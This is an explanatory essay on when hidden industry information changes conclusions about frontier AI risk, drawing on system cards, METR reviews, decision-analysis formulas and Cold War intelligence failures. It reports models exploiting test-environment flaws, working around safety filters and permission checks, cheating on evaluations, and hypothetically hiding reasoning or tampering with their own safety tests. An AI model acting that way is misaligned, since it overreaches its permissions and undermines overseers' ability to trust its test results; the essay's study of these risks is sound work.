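# When Non-Public Information Changes Conclusions about Frontier AI Risk

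## What is hidden, who holds it, and what it means to change a conclusion

Non-public information about frontier AI is what companies and governments know about the most capable AI systems but outsiders cannot see. Some of it is commercially confidential, such as the make-up of a model's training data, and some may be legally classified. Regulators, researchers and journalists mostly have to judge how dangerous the systems are without this information, and their conclusions might change if they had it.

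Non-public information would change some conclusions about frontier AI risk but not others. Much depends on which fact is missing and who, if anyone, has it.

### Frontier models, their builders and their testers

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. It is a single program that can write, translate, analyse data, produce software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Developers train the model to do these things rather than programming each ability by hand. They run huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network, a web of simple processing units, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units to reduce the network's mistakes. Further training makes the model a usable product and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Nobody, including the developer, can reliably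 trace why the finished model gives a particular answer.

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. Few organisations can afford this. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. An outside scientist who doubts a company's account of its model therefore cannot build a second one to check.

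Developers also do much of the testing, and they publish the results in a system card, a document on how they trained and tested a model and what its limits are. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, the company ran most of the tests in-house. Third-party assessors, outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims, ran some of the rest. They included METR, a research group that measures how well AI systems work on their own. Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined an earlier Anthropic model, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on multi-step simulated cyberattacks.

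A risk assessment draws several kinds of claims from such results. Claims about capability concern what a model can do. Anthropic judged that its September 2026 model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Claims about a model's tendency to misbehave concern what it does in practice. When Anthropic monitored its internal deployment (its own staff's use of the model), it caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Claims about safeguards concern the filters, access limits and monitoring around the model. Anthropic had found no jailbreak (a way of getting past the filters) of critical severity.

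An assessor uses these to reach a bottom line, the overall judgement about likely harm. Anthropic's bottom line was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts against human intentions, was "low". Its risk reports have a limited scope. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out that the August 2026 edition covers misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons, but leaves out matters such as mass job losses.

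An outsider can rerun some capability tests on the public version of a model, but nobody can recompute the 0.01% figure without Anthropic's logs.

### Four kinds of information

Published information is whatever anyone can look up, such as the system card just described. The card is more than 200 pages long and includes results unflattering to the company. For example, an outside tester observed that the model had exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it.

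Semi-public information is what well-connected outsiders learn from conversations, rumours and leaks before it is published. In *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a searchable online store. One was a draft announcement of a model named Claude Mythos, which the company believed was far better at hacking than any other model. Two security researchers had found the files separately. Most semi-public information spreads more privately, between friends at different companies.

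Developers keep company-confidential information internal or share it with a few outsiders on agreed terms. For example, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report using a version with five passages missing from the public one, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

State-classified information is information that a government protects by law. *Testimony of Joseph Nye* (Nye, 1996) mentions a standard Cold War case, the size of the warhead on the Soviet SS-20 missile. Clear examples about AI are harder to find because such information is secret. In mid-2026 the US government issued an emergency export control directive that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded by shutting them down for every user. The directive cited immediate national security concerns, according to Simula's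 *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. An outsider cannot tell from that phrase whether the decision was based on classified evidence.

### Published later, or never

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck and Anders say insiders have information that outsiders get "later or never". Information that outsiders get later calls for a different response than information they never get.

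Mythos belongs to the first. On 7 April, twelve days after the leak, Anthropic released its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, with test results that the leaked draft had only summarised. Anyone who could wait two weeks to judge the model did not need an inside source.

Other delays are longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its risk report of 14 August 2026. The 133 million exchanges took place over eleven months. An assessor who vouched for the filters that spring would not have known they had been off for these exchanges. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that Anthropic itself had not noticed the gap earlier. Interviews with its staff would therefore not have revealed the gap, but an inspection of its systems might have.

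Some facts may never become public. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that only companies have access to: logs of how users interact with a model, reports of safety incidents, the data and methods for fine-tuning (the later training that shapes a model's behaviour), and internal measures of performance and safety. Companies release some of this material, as the August disclosure shows, but they choose what to release. Anthropic's February risk report lists one appendix in its table of contents only as redacted. Since waiting does not help with material like that, an assessor has to gain access to it, infer it from other evidence or reach a judgement that does not depend on it.

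### What developers know and why they withhold it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this imbalance information asymmetry and lists it as one of four obstacles to managing AI risk. Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal tests, but they keep much of this undisclosed. Bengio and colleagues add that leading companies have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. They relied on evidence published before December 2025, and a later disclosure supports their claim. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed Model 2, an internal model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company has no plans to release Model 2.

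Bengio and colleagues accept that companies can have legitimate reasons for silence. They give three in connection with training data: protecting intellectual property, keeping a competitive advantage and improving the security of the model. These reasons carry weight, since a full recipe would help rivals and perhaps attackers. The same silence can also cover up bad practice, for instance training on copyrighted or unlicensed material. An outsider who meets a refusal usually cannot tell which of these explains it. (Companies can also mislead by what they do publish, which is a separate problem.)

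Training data is one example of non-public information that matters for safety. Researchers have shown that removing certain material before training can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological threats. Whether a developer did this, and how thoroughly, can therefore affect how much harm its model could do, but companies usually limit what they share about it.

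New rules have narrowed the gap somewhat. The European Union and California now require developers to share some information about risks, and several jurisdictions have begun to protect whistleblowers. Even so, Bengio and colleagues found that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks.

### Secrets and mysteries

Access can only reveal what somebody already knows. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who had chaired the National Intelligence Council, which produces the US intelligence agencies' long-range estimates, made this point to a commission on intelligence reform in 1996. He distinguished secrets, which can be stolen, like the size of that Soviet warhead, from mysteries, which can't be stolen because the people one would steal from don't have the answer either. His example of a mystery was whether Boris Yeltsin, then president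 of Russia, would still be in power a year later, which Yeltsin himself did not know.

Nye thought that the end of the Cold War had raised the share of mysteries among the questions that policymakers ask, and warned that agencies proud of their stolen secrets could lose sight of this. He compared clandestine reports to a few fine pieces of a jigsaw puzzle. Open sources often supplied the picture on the box, without which analysts could not tell where the pieces went. He guessed that clandestine sources might supply 90% of the answer to a question about North Korea, and 10% of the answer to one about the environment. Treverton (2021), who chaired the same council two decades after Nye, wrote in *Global Trends* that secret information is hardly any help when looking more than a year or so ahead.

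Questions about AI divide in the same way.

| Question | Who can answer it now | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing power went into a training run? | The developer | Secret |
| What data did the model learn from? | The developer | Secret |
| How did an unreleased model score on dangerous-capability tests? | The developer, sometimes an outside tester | Secret |
| What will the next generation of models be able to do? | Nobody with confidence | Mystery |
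| How will a model behave in situations that no test covered? | Nobody with confidence | Mystery |
| Will AI help cyberattackers more than defenders? | Nobody with confidence | Mystery |

A company may not know what its next generation of models will be able to do, even though it designs the training. Bengio and colleagues describe some capabilities as "hard to predict, even with full information about the training setup". According to Buck and Anders, ChatGPT's success in 2022 seems to have surprised even the people who had worked on it.

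Mythos Preview shows how a mystery can become a secret. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* explains that the model's hacking skill came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work, and that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks. Before that training began, the strength of the skill was a mystery, even if the company's staff guessed well. Once they had tested the model, the answer was a secret, and by April it was public. Someone with access to all the company's files before training could have learned the plan for the training run but not what it would produce.

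The distinction between secrets and mysteries is imperfect, because knowing a secret can help people reason about a mystery. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data, before Google's DeepMind published them. Buck and Anders think this knowledge would have helped outsiders predict AI progress. It would have improved their forecasts without making them certain.

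### Three ways in which new information can matter

An assessor who obtains a hidden fact may change their estimate of risk, their confidence in that estimate, or the decision based on it. Anthropic's ratings in 2026 include an example of each of the first two effects, and a decision that did not change.

In February Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "very low", and in August it raised this estimate to "low". The rating for automated AI research stayed at "low", but *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* expresses noticeably less confidence in it because the company's best tests had saturated, meaning that models now score so near the top that the tests can no longer distinguish a safe level of ability from a worrying one. In September METR's outside testing produced findings consistent with the company's rating, which is a reason for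 somewhat more confidence in an unchanged estimate. As for the decision, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September, with misalignment risk at the higher rating.

Estimate and confidence are not fully separate. Anthropic attributed the move from "very low" to "low" to its own increased uncertainty, after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Invented numbers show how doubt alone can raise an estimate. Take an assessor who is sure that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. Some incidents come to light, and the assessor now thinks it equally likely that the true figure is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The new estimate is the average of the two:

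0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0055

The risk is now 5.5 in 1,000, more than five times the old figure, although the assessor still thinks the old figure has an even chance of being right.

Whether this changes the decision depends on the decision threshold, the probability of danger at which the best action changes. Suppose a company and a regulator learn the same fact and agree on what it means for the risk. The company, which would hold a model back only if the probability of danger were above 1 in 50, would release it both before and after the news. The regulator, whose threshold is 1 in 200, would have allowed the release before the news but would block it now.

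Real decisions also have more than two options. The leaked draft on Mythos described a model that Anthropic thought too risky for an ordinary launch, and a plan to give organisations that defend software early access so that they could repair their systems first. The test results had changed how the company would release the model and to whom. The value of information is how much better a decision is likely to be if one learns a fact beforehand. It is zero when no possible answer would change the choice, so an outsider deciding whether to pursue a hidden fact needs to consider how it could affect the decision.

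## Working out whether a missing fact could change the decision

An assessor can estimate what a hidden fact is worth before asking anyone for it. They start with the decision and the claims it depends on, then use a calculation from the 1960s to check whether any answer could justify the effort of getting it.

### The decision and its load-bearing assumptions

The first step is to list the options. For a frontier model, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), these cover whether, how and under what conditions the developer releases it. Journalists and researchers don't make the decision themselves, so they can list the options of whoever they hope to inform.

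The next things to identify are the load-bearing assumptions, the supporting claims whose failure would change the conclusion. Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* uses the term in a method that grew out of military planning. His example is a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan fails if the guest isn't free, so the guest's availability is a load-bearing assumption. On a first date it is also vulnerable, meaning that events could easily overturn it, while for a spouse's birthday it is fairly safe. Dewar advises planners to concentrate on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

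METR drew up such a list in November 2025, when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It first measured the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. METR projected that OpenAI's models might reach at most about 13 and a half hours by April 2026. It judged that even a 20-hour time horizon would be too short for the two dangers it was examining: AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold, and AI that keeps itself running outside human control.

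Much of this depended on things METR could not see, so it listed five key assumptions and, beside each, what OpenAI had told it. METR did not verify OpenAI's statements. The table takes three of these points and adds hypothetical findings that would overturn them.

| What METR assumed | A finding that would overturn it (invented) | Could the bottom line change? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had shared every technique known to improve performance drastically | An in-house tool with which the model finishes 30-hour tasks | Yes, since 30 hours is past the 20-hour mark |
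| Training had not pushed the model to hide its reasoning | Training that rewarded concealment | Yes, since METR's test results might be misleading |
| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work | The model had been running its own safety tests | Yes, since it could have tampered with the evidence |

METR also checked its own possible mistakes this way. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting the model's cheating as success raised it to 3 hours 50 minutes. Both figures were far below 20 hours, so there was no reason to seek private information to settle which was right.

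Even a very uncertain number may not be worth pursuing if the conclusion doesn't depend on it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, and got a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, because the long-term trend and other benchmark scores suggested that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art. OpenAI had supplied those benchmark scores, so a sceptic would do better to ask about them than about the time horizon.

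Some arguments depend on so many claims that almost any undisclosed fact could matter. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The fragment has seven components, which the paper assumes are independent and must all hold. For 95% confidence in the whole, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. If a hidden document then lowered confidence in one component to 80%, confidence in the whole would drop to about 77%. An argument is less vulnerable to a single hidden fact when separate lines of evidence support the same claim.

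Barrett and colleagues also propose a score for choosing which doubt to investigate first. In its simplest form, it adds the probability that the doubt is justified to the gain in confidence from dispelling it, then divides by the effort required. In their example, a doubt about whether monitoring would catch a new kind of cyberattack within a day scores 1.38, and a doubt about whether staff would shut the system down under pressure scores 0.85. The score suits a developer who must deal with every doubt eventually, but it leaves out the decision threshold. With the example's made-up inputs, dispelling the first doubt raises confidence from 17% to 25%. If release requires 95%, the developer should hold the model back either way.

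### How far a finding moves the estimate

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. It is simplest in odds, where a probability of 10% becomes 1 to 9:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of danger before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are those afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. Suppose a company has a private test that raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models (its sensitivity) and 10% of safe ones (its false-positive rate). An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so it turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into posterior odds of 9 to 9, a probability of 50%. A result with no alarm has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or one ninth, so it turns the same prior odds into 1 to 81, a probability of about 1.2%.

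Whether either result matters depends on the decision threshold. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and C the cost of a delay that prevents the loss. Release has an expected cost of p × L, and delay costs C whether or not the model is dangerous. The two are equal when

p = C / L

If the loss is 100 and delay costs 5, in whatever unit, the threshold is 5%. Above that, delay is the cheaper choice.

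### What information is worth

In 1966, Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, published a method for pricing information. He imagined a construction firm bidding for a contract that would go to the lowest bidder, and asked how much the firm should pay to learn the lowest rival bid. The answer is the firm's expected profit if it learns that bid before making its own, minus its expected profit if it doesn't. This is the value of a perfectly reliable informant, whom Howard called a clairvoyant, and an informant who is sometimes wrong is worth less.

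The CIA had a similar problem deciding which facts about Soviet weapons were most worth knowing. In *A Value for Information*, a declassified agency article, Oldham asked whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles or the exact number of interceptors meant to shoot missiles down. He described a method for comparing the value of such facts, since the comparison affects which intelligence systems to buy and how to use them.

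For the choice between release and delay, Howard's idea gives these formulas, in which "min" means the smaller of two numbers:

cost without information = min(p × L, C)

cost with perfect information = p × C

value of perfect information = min(p × L, C) − p × C

With perfect information the company delays only if the model really is dangerous. An imperfect test needs two more symbols, s for its sensitivity and f for its false-positive rate. The chance of an alarm is then a = p × s + (1 − p) × f, and

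cost with the test = min(p × s × L, a × C) + min(p × (1 − s) × L, (1 − a) × C)

value of the test = min(p × L, C) − cost with the test

The first "min" in the cost formula covers an alarm and the second a clear result. In each case the company chooses release or delay, whichever has the lower cost given what it has learned. According to the University of Illinois' *ECE 307*, a course on engineering decisions, the value of information is never below zero, since at worst the decision stays the same, and never above the value of perfect information. Both limits apply before subtracting the cost of getting the information.

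The formulas average over every possible answer, so a question may have been worth asking even if the answer changed nothing. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Those questions were worth asking because OpenAI could have answered differently.

### A worked example

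With the loss of 100, the delay cost of 5 and a 10% prior that the model is dangerous, releasing without the test has an expected cost of 10, so the company delays and pays 5. With the test, an alarm comes 18% of the time, half from dangerous models and half from safe ones. The company delays in those cases, which adds 0.18 × 5 = 0.9 to the expected cost. If there is no alarm, it releases the model. The overall chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it is 1%, which adds 0.01 × 100 = 1. The total is 1.9, so the test saves 3.1, compared with 4.5 for a perfect test.

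With a prior of 1%, the company would release if it had no test, at an expected loss of 1. An alarm raises the probability of danger to 8.3%, which is over the threshold, so the company would delay. With the test, the expected loss falls to 0.108 × 5 + 0.001 × 100 = 0.64, so the same test is now worth only 0.36.

A weaker test might catch 60% of dangerous models and raise a false alarm for 30% of safe ones. An alarm would double the odds of danger, but with a 1% prior, that raises the probability only to about 2%. This is still below 5%, so the company should release the model anyway, and the test is worth nothing. A company that acted on every alarm would have an expected cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the cost of ignoring the test.

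| Prior | Test | Danger after an alarm | Danger after a clear result | Cost without test | Cost with test | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Strong (90%, 10%) | 50% | 1.2% | 5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 1% | Strong (90%, 10%) | 8.3% | 0.11% | 1 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 10% | Weak (60%, 30%) | 18% | 6.0% | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1% | Weak (60%, 30%) | 2.0% | 0.57% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The weak test also wouldn't change the decision at the 10% prior. Even if it found no danger, the probability of danger would only fall to 6%, and the company would still delay.

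Doctors have had a version of this reasoning since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer described the threshold model, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*. A test is useful only if the probability of disease lies between two limits. Below the lower limit, even a positive result would not justify treatment, and above the upper one, even a negative result would not justify withholding it. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, give formulas for both, which in the symbols used here become

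lower limit = f × C / (f × C + s × (L − C))

upper limit = (1 − f) × C / ((1 − f) × C + (1 − s) × (L − C))

The strong test is useful for priors from about 0.6% to 32%, and the weak one only from about 2.6% to 8.4%.

### Larger losses, less time and costly access

Information becomes more valuable as the possible loss grows, but only up to a point. The next table keeps the prior at 1% and the cost of delay at 5.

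| Loss | Threshold | Best choice without a test | Value of strong test | Value of weak test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | Release | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 5% | Release | 0.36 | 0 |
| 300 | 1.7% | Release | 2.16 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | Delay | 3.46 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | Delay | 0 | 0 |

At a loss of 10,000, the chance of danger is still 0.11% after the strong test finds none, which is too high for release. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would be that large needs a far more accurate test and gains nothing from access to a mediocre one.

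Time pressure can make delay more harmful. Suppose organisations urgently need the model to repair their software before attackers get a similar one, so that the loss from delay is 20 instead of 5. With the loss from a dangerous release back at 100, the threshold rises to 20%. At the 1% prior, the strong test loses all its value, because the 8.3% probability of danger after an alarm is now too low to stop the release. At the 10% prior, its value rises from 3.1 to 5.4. Waiting for the result may also cause a loss. If that loss is 1 and the loss from delay is 5 as before, the test is still worth running at the 10% prior but not at the 1% prior.

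Urgency can also favour acting on weaker evidence. de Rooij and colleagues report a study that gave doctors hypothetical patients with HIV who might have tuberculosis. The doctors' choices implied that they would treat stable patients in hospital once the probability of tuberculosis reached 79.6%, but unstable ones at 3.4%, because an untreated infection could do them serious harm. A regulator who suspects that a model already in use is causing damage may likewise have to restrict it before the private evidence arrives.

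Access takes money and staff time, and it may also reduce an evaluator's independence. METR did its June 2026 evaluation under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI block conclusions drawn from non-public information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the four participating companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its core assessment.

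Nobody can measure the drawbacks of such terms exactly, but accepting them makes sense only if the drawbacks don't exceed the value of the information. In the example with a 1% prior, access to the strong test is not worth accepting if its drawbacks total more than 0.36. Narrower access, such as written answers to a few questions, may bring the total below that limit.

### The objection that the priors are invented

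One objection is that nobody knows whether the prior is 1% or 10%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe and each estimate is one person's judgement. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers in them, which makes the analyses hard to use for setting risk thresholds. Forecasts can also change greatly with the wording of the question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites 2023 forecasts with median dates of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour, although the two milestones sound similar.

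This is a good objection to quoting 0.36 as if someone had measured it, but a weaker one to the method, which often needs only a range. An assessor who puts the danger anywhere between 1% and 30% should want the strong test if it is cheap, because its result could change the decision at any probability in that range. The test would not help two colleagues who put the danger at 0.1% and 50%, because no result would change either one's choice. If the plausible range includes the threshold, the uncertainty is a reason to investigate further, because perfect information is worth most when the prior is exactly at the threshold.

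The test's accuracy may also be a guess, and the conclusion in this example depends on it. At the 1% prior, raising the false-positive rate from 10% to 20% lowers the probability of danger after an alarm to 4.3% and the value of the test to zero. Sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the answer changes, reveals this kind of dependence. In this case an assessor should find out how often the test flags safe models as dangerous before negotiating for its results. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes a more formal version, the expected value of partial perfect information, which measures the most that anyone could gain by learning more about a single input.

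The threshold is open to dispute too. In a Rwandan study that de Rooij and colleagues review, health workers' intuitive threshold for treating tuberculosis was 52.5%, while calculations put it between 2.7% and 11.9%. The gap may arise partly because health workers are more averse to harm from needless treatment than to harm from untreated disease. *The threshold model revisited* likewise finds that doctors do not act at the calculated thresholds. Officials deciding about AI may also depart from them. If officials state the losses they have assumed, others can at least see whether a disagreement is about the danger or about the losses from delay.

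When it isn't possible to estimate even a rough range, it may be better to change the decision than to keep looking for facts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends strategies that are flexible, adaptive and robust to shocks. A reversible release to a small group would reduce the possible loss, which would make it less important to know the missing fact in advance.

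### Dangers that nobody has listed

A list of assumptions covers only the dangers that people have thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the central limitation of current risk analysis. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and mostly need to find out how often a drug causes it, whereas analysts of frontier AI cannot even list the events that need probabilities. If the list is incomplete, the prior may be too low, and the formulas won't show the error.

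Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios while insurance underwriters, working separately, estimate the probability and cost of each. The groups would repeat the exercise regularly. The US terrorism insurance programme offers a precedent, having asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Each new scenario gives an assessor another fact to ask about. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the procedure cannot remove all the ambiguity.

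Outsiders can also help with the list. In late 2000, Dewar's team pointed out to a manufacturer that its plans seemed to assume an endless economic boom. The head of planning was surprised, and the downturn began before the company had fully considered the possibility. Dewar recommends showing newcomers a list of assumptions and telling them that these are all the planners could think of, which invites them to add what seems obvious. Barrett and colleagues similarly want people from outside the developer to challenge its safety case.

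The remaining option is exploratory access, in which an assessor looks around without a fixed list of questions. Such an inspection might have caught the lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters.

The value of exploratory access can also be estimated, though more roughly. In the example with a 1% prior, suppose there is a 2% chance that an open-ended visit uncovers something that raises the probability of danger to 30%. The company would then delay, with a loss of 5, instead of releasing, with an expected loss of 30. That saves 25, so the visit is worth 0.02 × 25 = 0.5, more than the strong test at the same prior. The 2% is a guess, but a short first visit is an easy way to improve it, because an assessor who finds several surprises in two days has good reason to ask for two weeks.

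## How often secret reporting changed intelligence estimates

The 2% in that example would be less of a guess if someone had recorded how often hidden facts overturn conclusions. Frontier AI is too new to have much of a record, but governments have spent decades collecting secrets to supplement public information, and the United States has declassified many of the resulting judgements. These include National Intelligence Estimates, which the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* describes as the US agencies' most formal assessments of a security issue. The agencies sometimes rewrote an estimate soon after a new secret source came in, so the two versions can be compared.

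### The missile gap

In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States. The public evidence was a series of Soviet successes in space and the boasts about them. In *Current Status of Soviet and Satellite Military Forces and Indications of Military Intentions* (Cabell, 1961), a memorandum for Kennedy, the acting head of the CIA explained that Soviet propaganda had used those successes to exaggerate the country's missile strength.

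The American agencies had secret evidence of their own, but it was too thin to establish how many launchers the Soviets had. In June 1961 their joint estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), put the number at 50 to 100, although analysts had not confirmed any launch site outside the test range. The agencies called the figure a "general approximation", and it rested mainly on their sense of the programme's pace and a judgement about how much they had failed to detect. The State Department's intelligence chief preferred 75 to 125. The armed services were much further apart, as they had been a year earlier according to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (May 1961).

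| | 1960 forecast for mid-1961 | June 1961 estimate | September 1961 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA (1960), then the joint estimate | 150 | 50–100 | 10–25 |
| Army and Navy | 50 | A few | 10–25 |
| Air Force | 200 | At least 120 | About 50 |

Satellite photographs ended most of the argument. The Guided Missile and Astronautics Intelligence Committee's *Soviet Surface-to-Surface Missile Deployment* (1961) records that by August a panel of missile analysts had pictures from four satellite missions. In early September, Cabell told Kennedy that the existing range of 50 to 100 was "probably too high". Later that month, the agencies lowered it to 10 to 25 in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), making the new maximum half the old minimum.

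Analysts had learned from the test range what a launch site looked like and could now look for the same layout elsewhere. They believed they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. Many of the places they had suspected had no launch complex. Two of the five confirmed or possible complexes were in places they had never suspected.

The new number mattered for decisions. In June the agencies thought Soviet missiles alone might already be able to attack every operational base of the US bomber force. In September they saw a grave threat to some American cities but only a limited one to US-based nuclear forces.

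The photographs changed the analysts' confidence in their estimate of the medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, but the estimate itself stayed at 250 to 300 launchers. Analysts had thought that these missiles belonged to mobile units, but the photographs showed them at fixed sites.

The revised estimate of 10 to 25 ICBMs was closer to the truth but still too high. An unsigned history on the website Weapons and Warfare calls it an exaggeration, and historians now commonly put the true number below ten. The Army and Navy had therefore been closest in June, when everyone had the same evidence, and the satellites later gave the others a reason to agree with them.

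A human source had less effect. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, supplied material that contradicted the high estimates. According to the same history, the material had no immediate impact because it clashed with what analysts expected and they were not yet sure they could trust him.

### Cuba in 1962

A year later, the same estimating system made one of its worst mistakes when the agencies argued, in September 1962, that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. As far as they knew, Moscow had never based such missiles outside its own territory, and taking the risk seemed out of character. Public evidence did little to correct them. The increase in Soviet shipping to Cuba was openly visible, but as late as 29 August the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency thought the extra traffic probably reflected trade.

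The introduction to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (Kent, 1994), a collection of essays by the man who ran the estimates from 1952 to 1967, openly admits the failure and credits John McCone, the director of the CIA, with the discovery of the missiles in Cuba. McCone ignored his analysts' advice and pressed for U-2 spy plane flights over the island because he reasoned that the anti-aircraft missiles arriving there must be there to protect something.

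The photographs reversed the estimate within days. An assessment that the State Department has since published listed at least 16 missiles with a range of about 1,900 kilometres, which Soviet crews could fire within 18 hours of a decision to launch. It forecast that the number would rise to 32, and that another 16 missiles with about twice the range would be ready in December. The photographs did not show the nuclear warheads, which were also on the island, or the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's reasons for taking the risk.

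The analysts had been wrong about a secret that could be discovered, but studying the reports they already had more carefully might not have corrected their mistake. McCone's doubt led to the flights, and an assessor's suspicion might similarly justify the kind of open-ended inspection described earlier.

### Iraq in 2002

Secret reporting moved the estimate of Iraq's weapons a long way in the wrong direction. The public record already gave grounds for suspicion, because Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had obstructed United Nations inspectors until they left in 1998. Outsiders could not tell whether it still had such weapons or was making more.

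An Iraqi defector in Germany, whom intelligence officers called Curveball, claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories on lorries. His account led US analysts to raise their estimate of the biological threat in 2000. In October 2002 they stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The CIA did not interview him until 2004, a year after the invasion.

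Curveball had lied. There were no mobile laboratories and no biological weapons, as the Carnegie Endowment (2005) points out in a commentary on the official commission that investigated the failure. The commentary also cites the commission's account of two CIA analysts who lost their positions for "causing waves" after questioning his reliability. One had reported serious doubts from Iraq in the summer and autumn of 2003. This was after the invasion, but the episode shows how hard it can be to withdraw a secret report once an organisation has committed itself to it.

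Secrecy also made the evidence look stronger than it was. Mercado (2005) writes in *Reexamining the Distinction Between Open Information and Secrets* that the CIA's spy-handling branch reportedly described a single source in several different ways, which may have led analysts to think they had several sources. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim has an even chance of being true, and one report supporting it has a likelihood ratio of 3. The report should raise the probability to 75%, but an analyst who mistakes it for three independent reports will multiply the odds by 27 and arrive at 96%.

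By early 2003 some of the best evidence was public. UN inspectors had returned, and in March their head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council they had found no evidence of banned activity in the mobile facilities they had examined. They had not searched everywhere, but they could check what Curveball had described.

### Iran in 1978 and 1979

In August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not in a revolutionary or even a "prerevolutionary" situation. The shah, a close American ally, fled the following January, and his government fell in February. Analysts had received very little information from secret reporting, which was more of a problem than being misled by it. The United States had few contacts in the opposition, partly because it did not want to offend the shah, and only a handful of CIA analysts worked on Iran.

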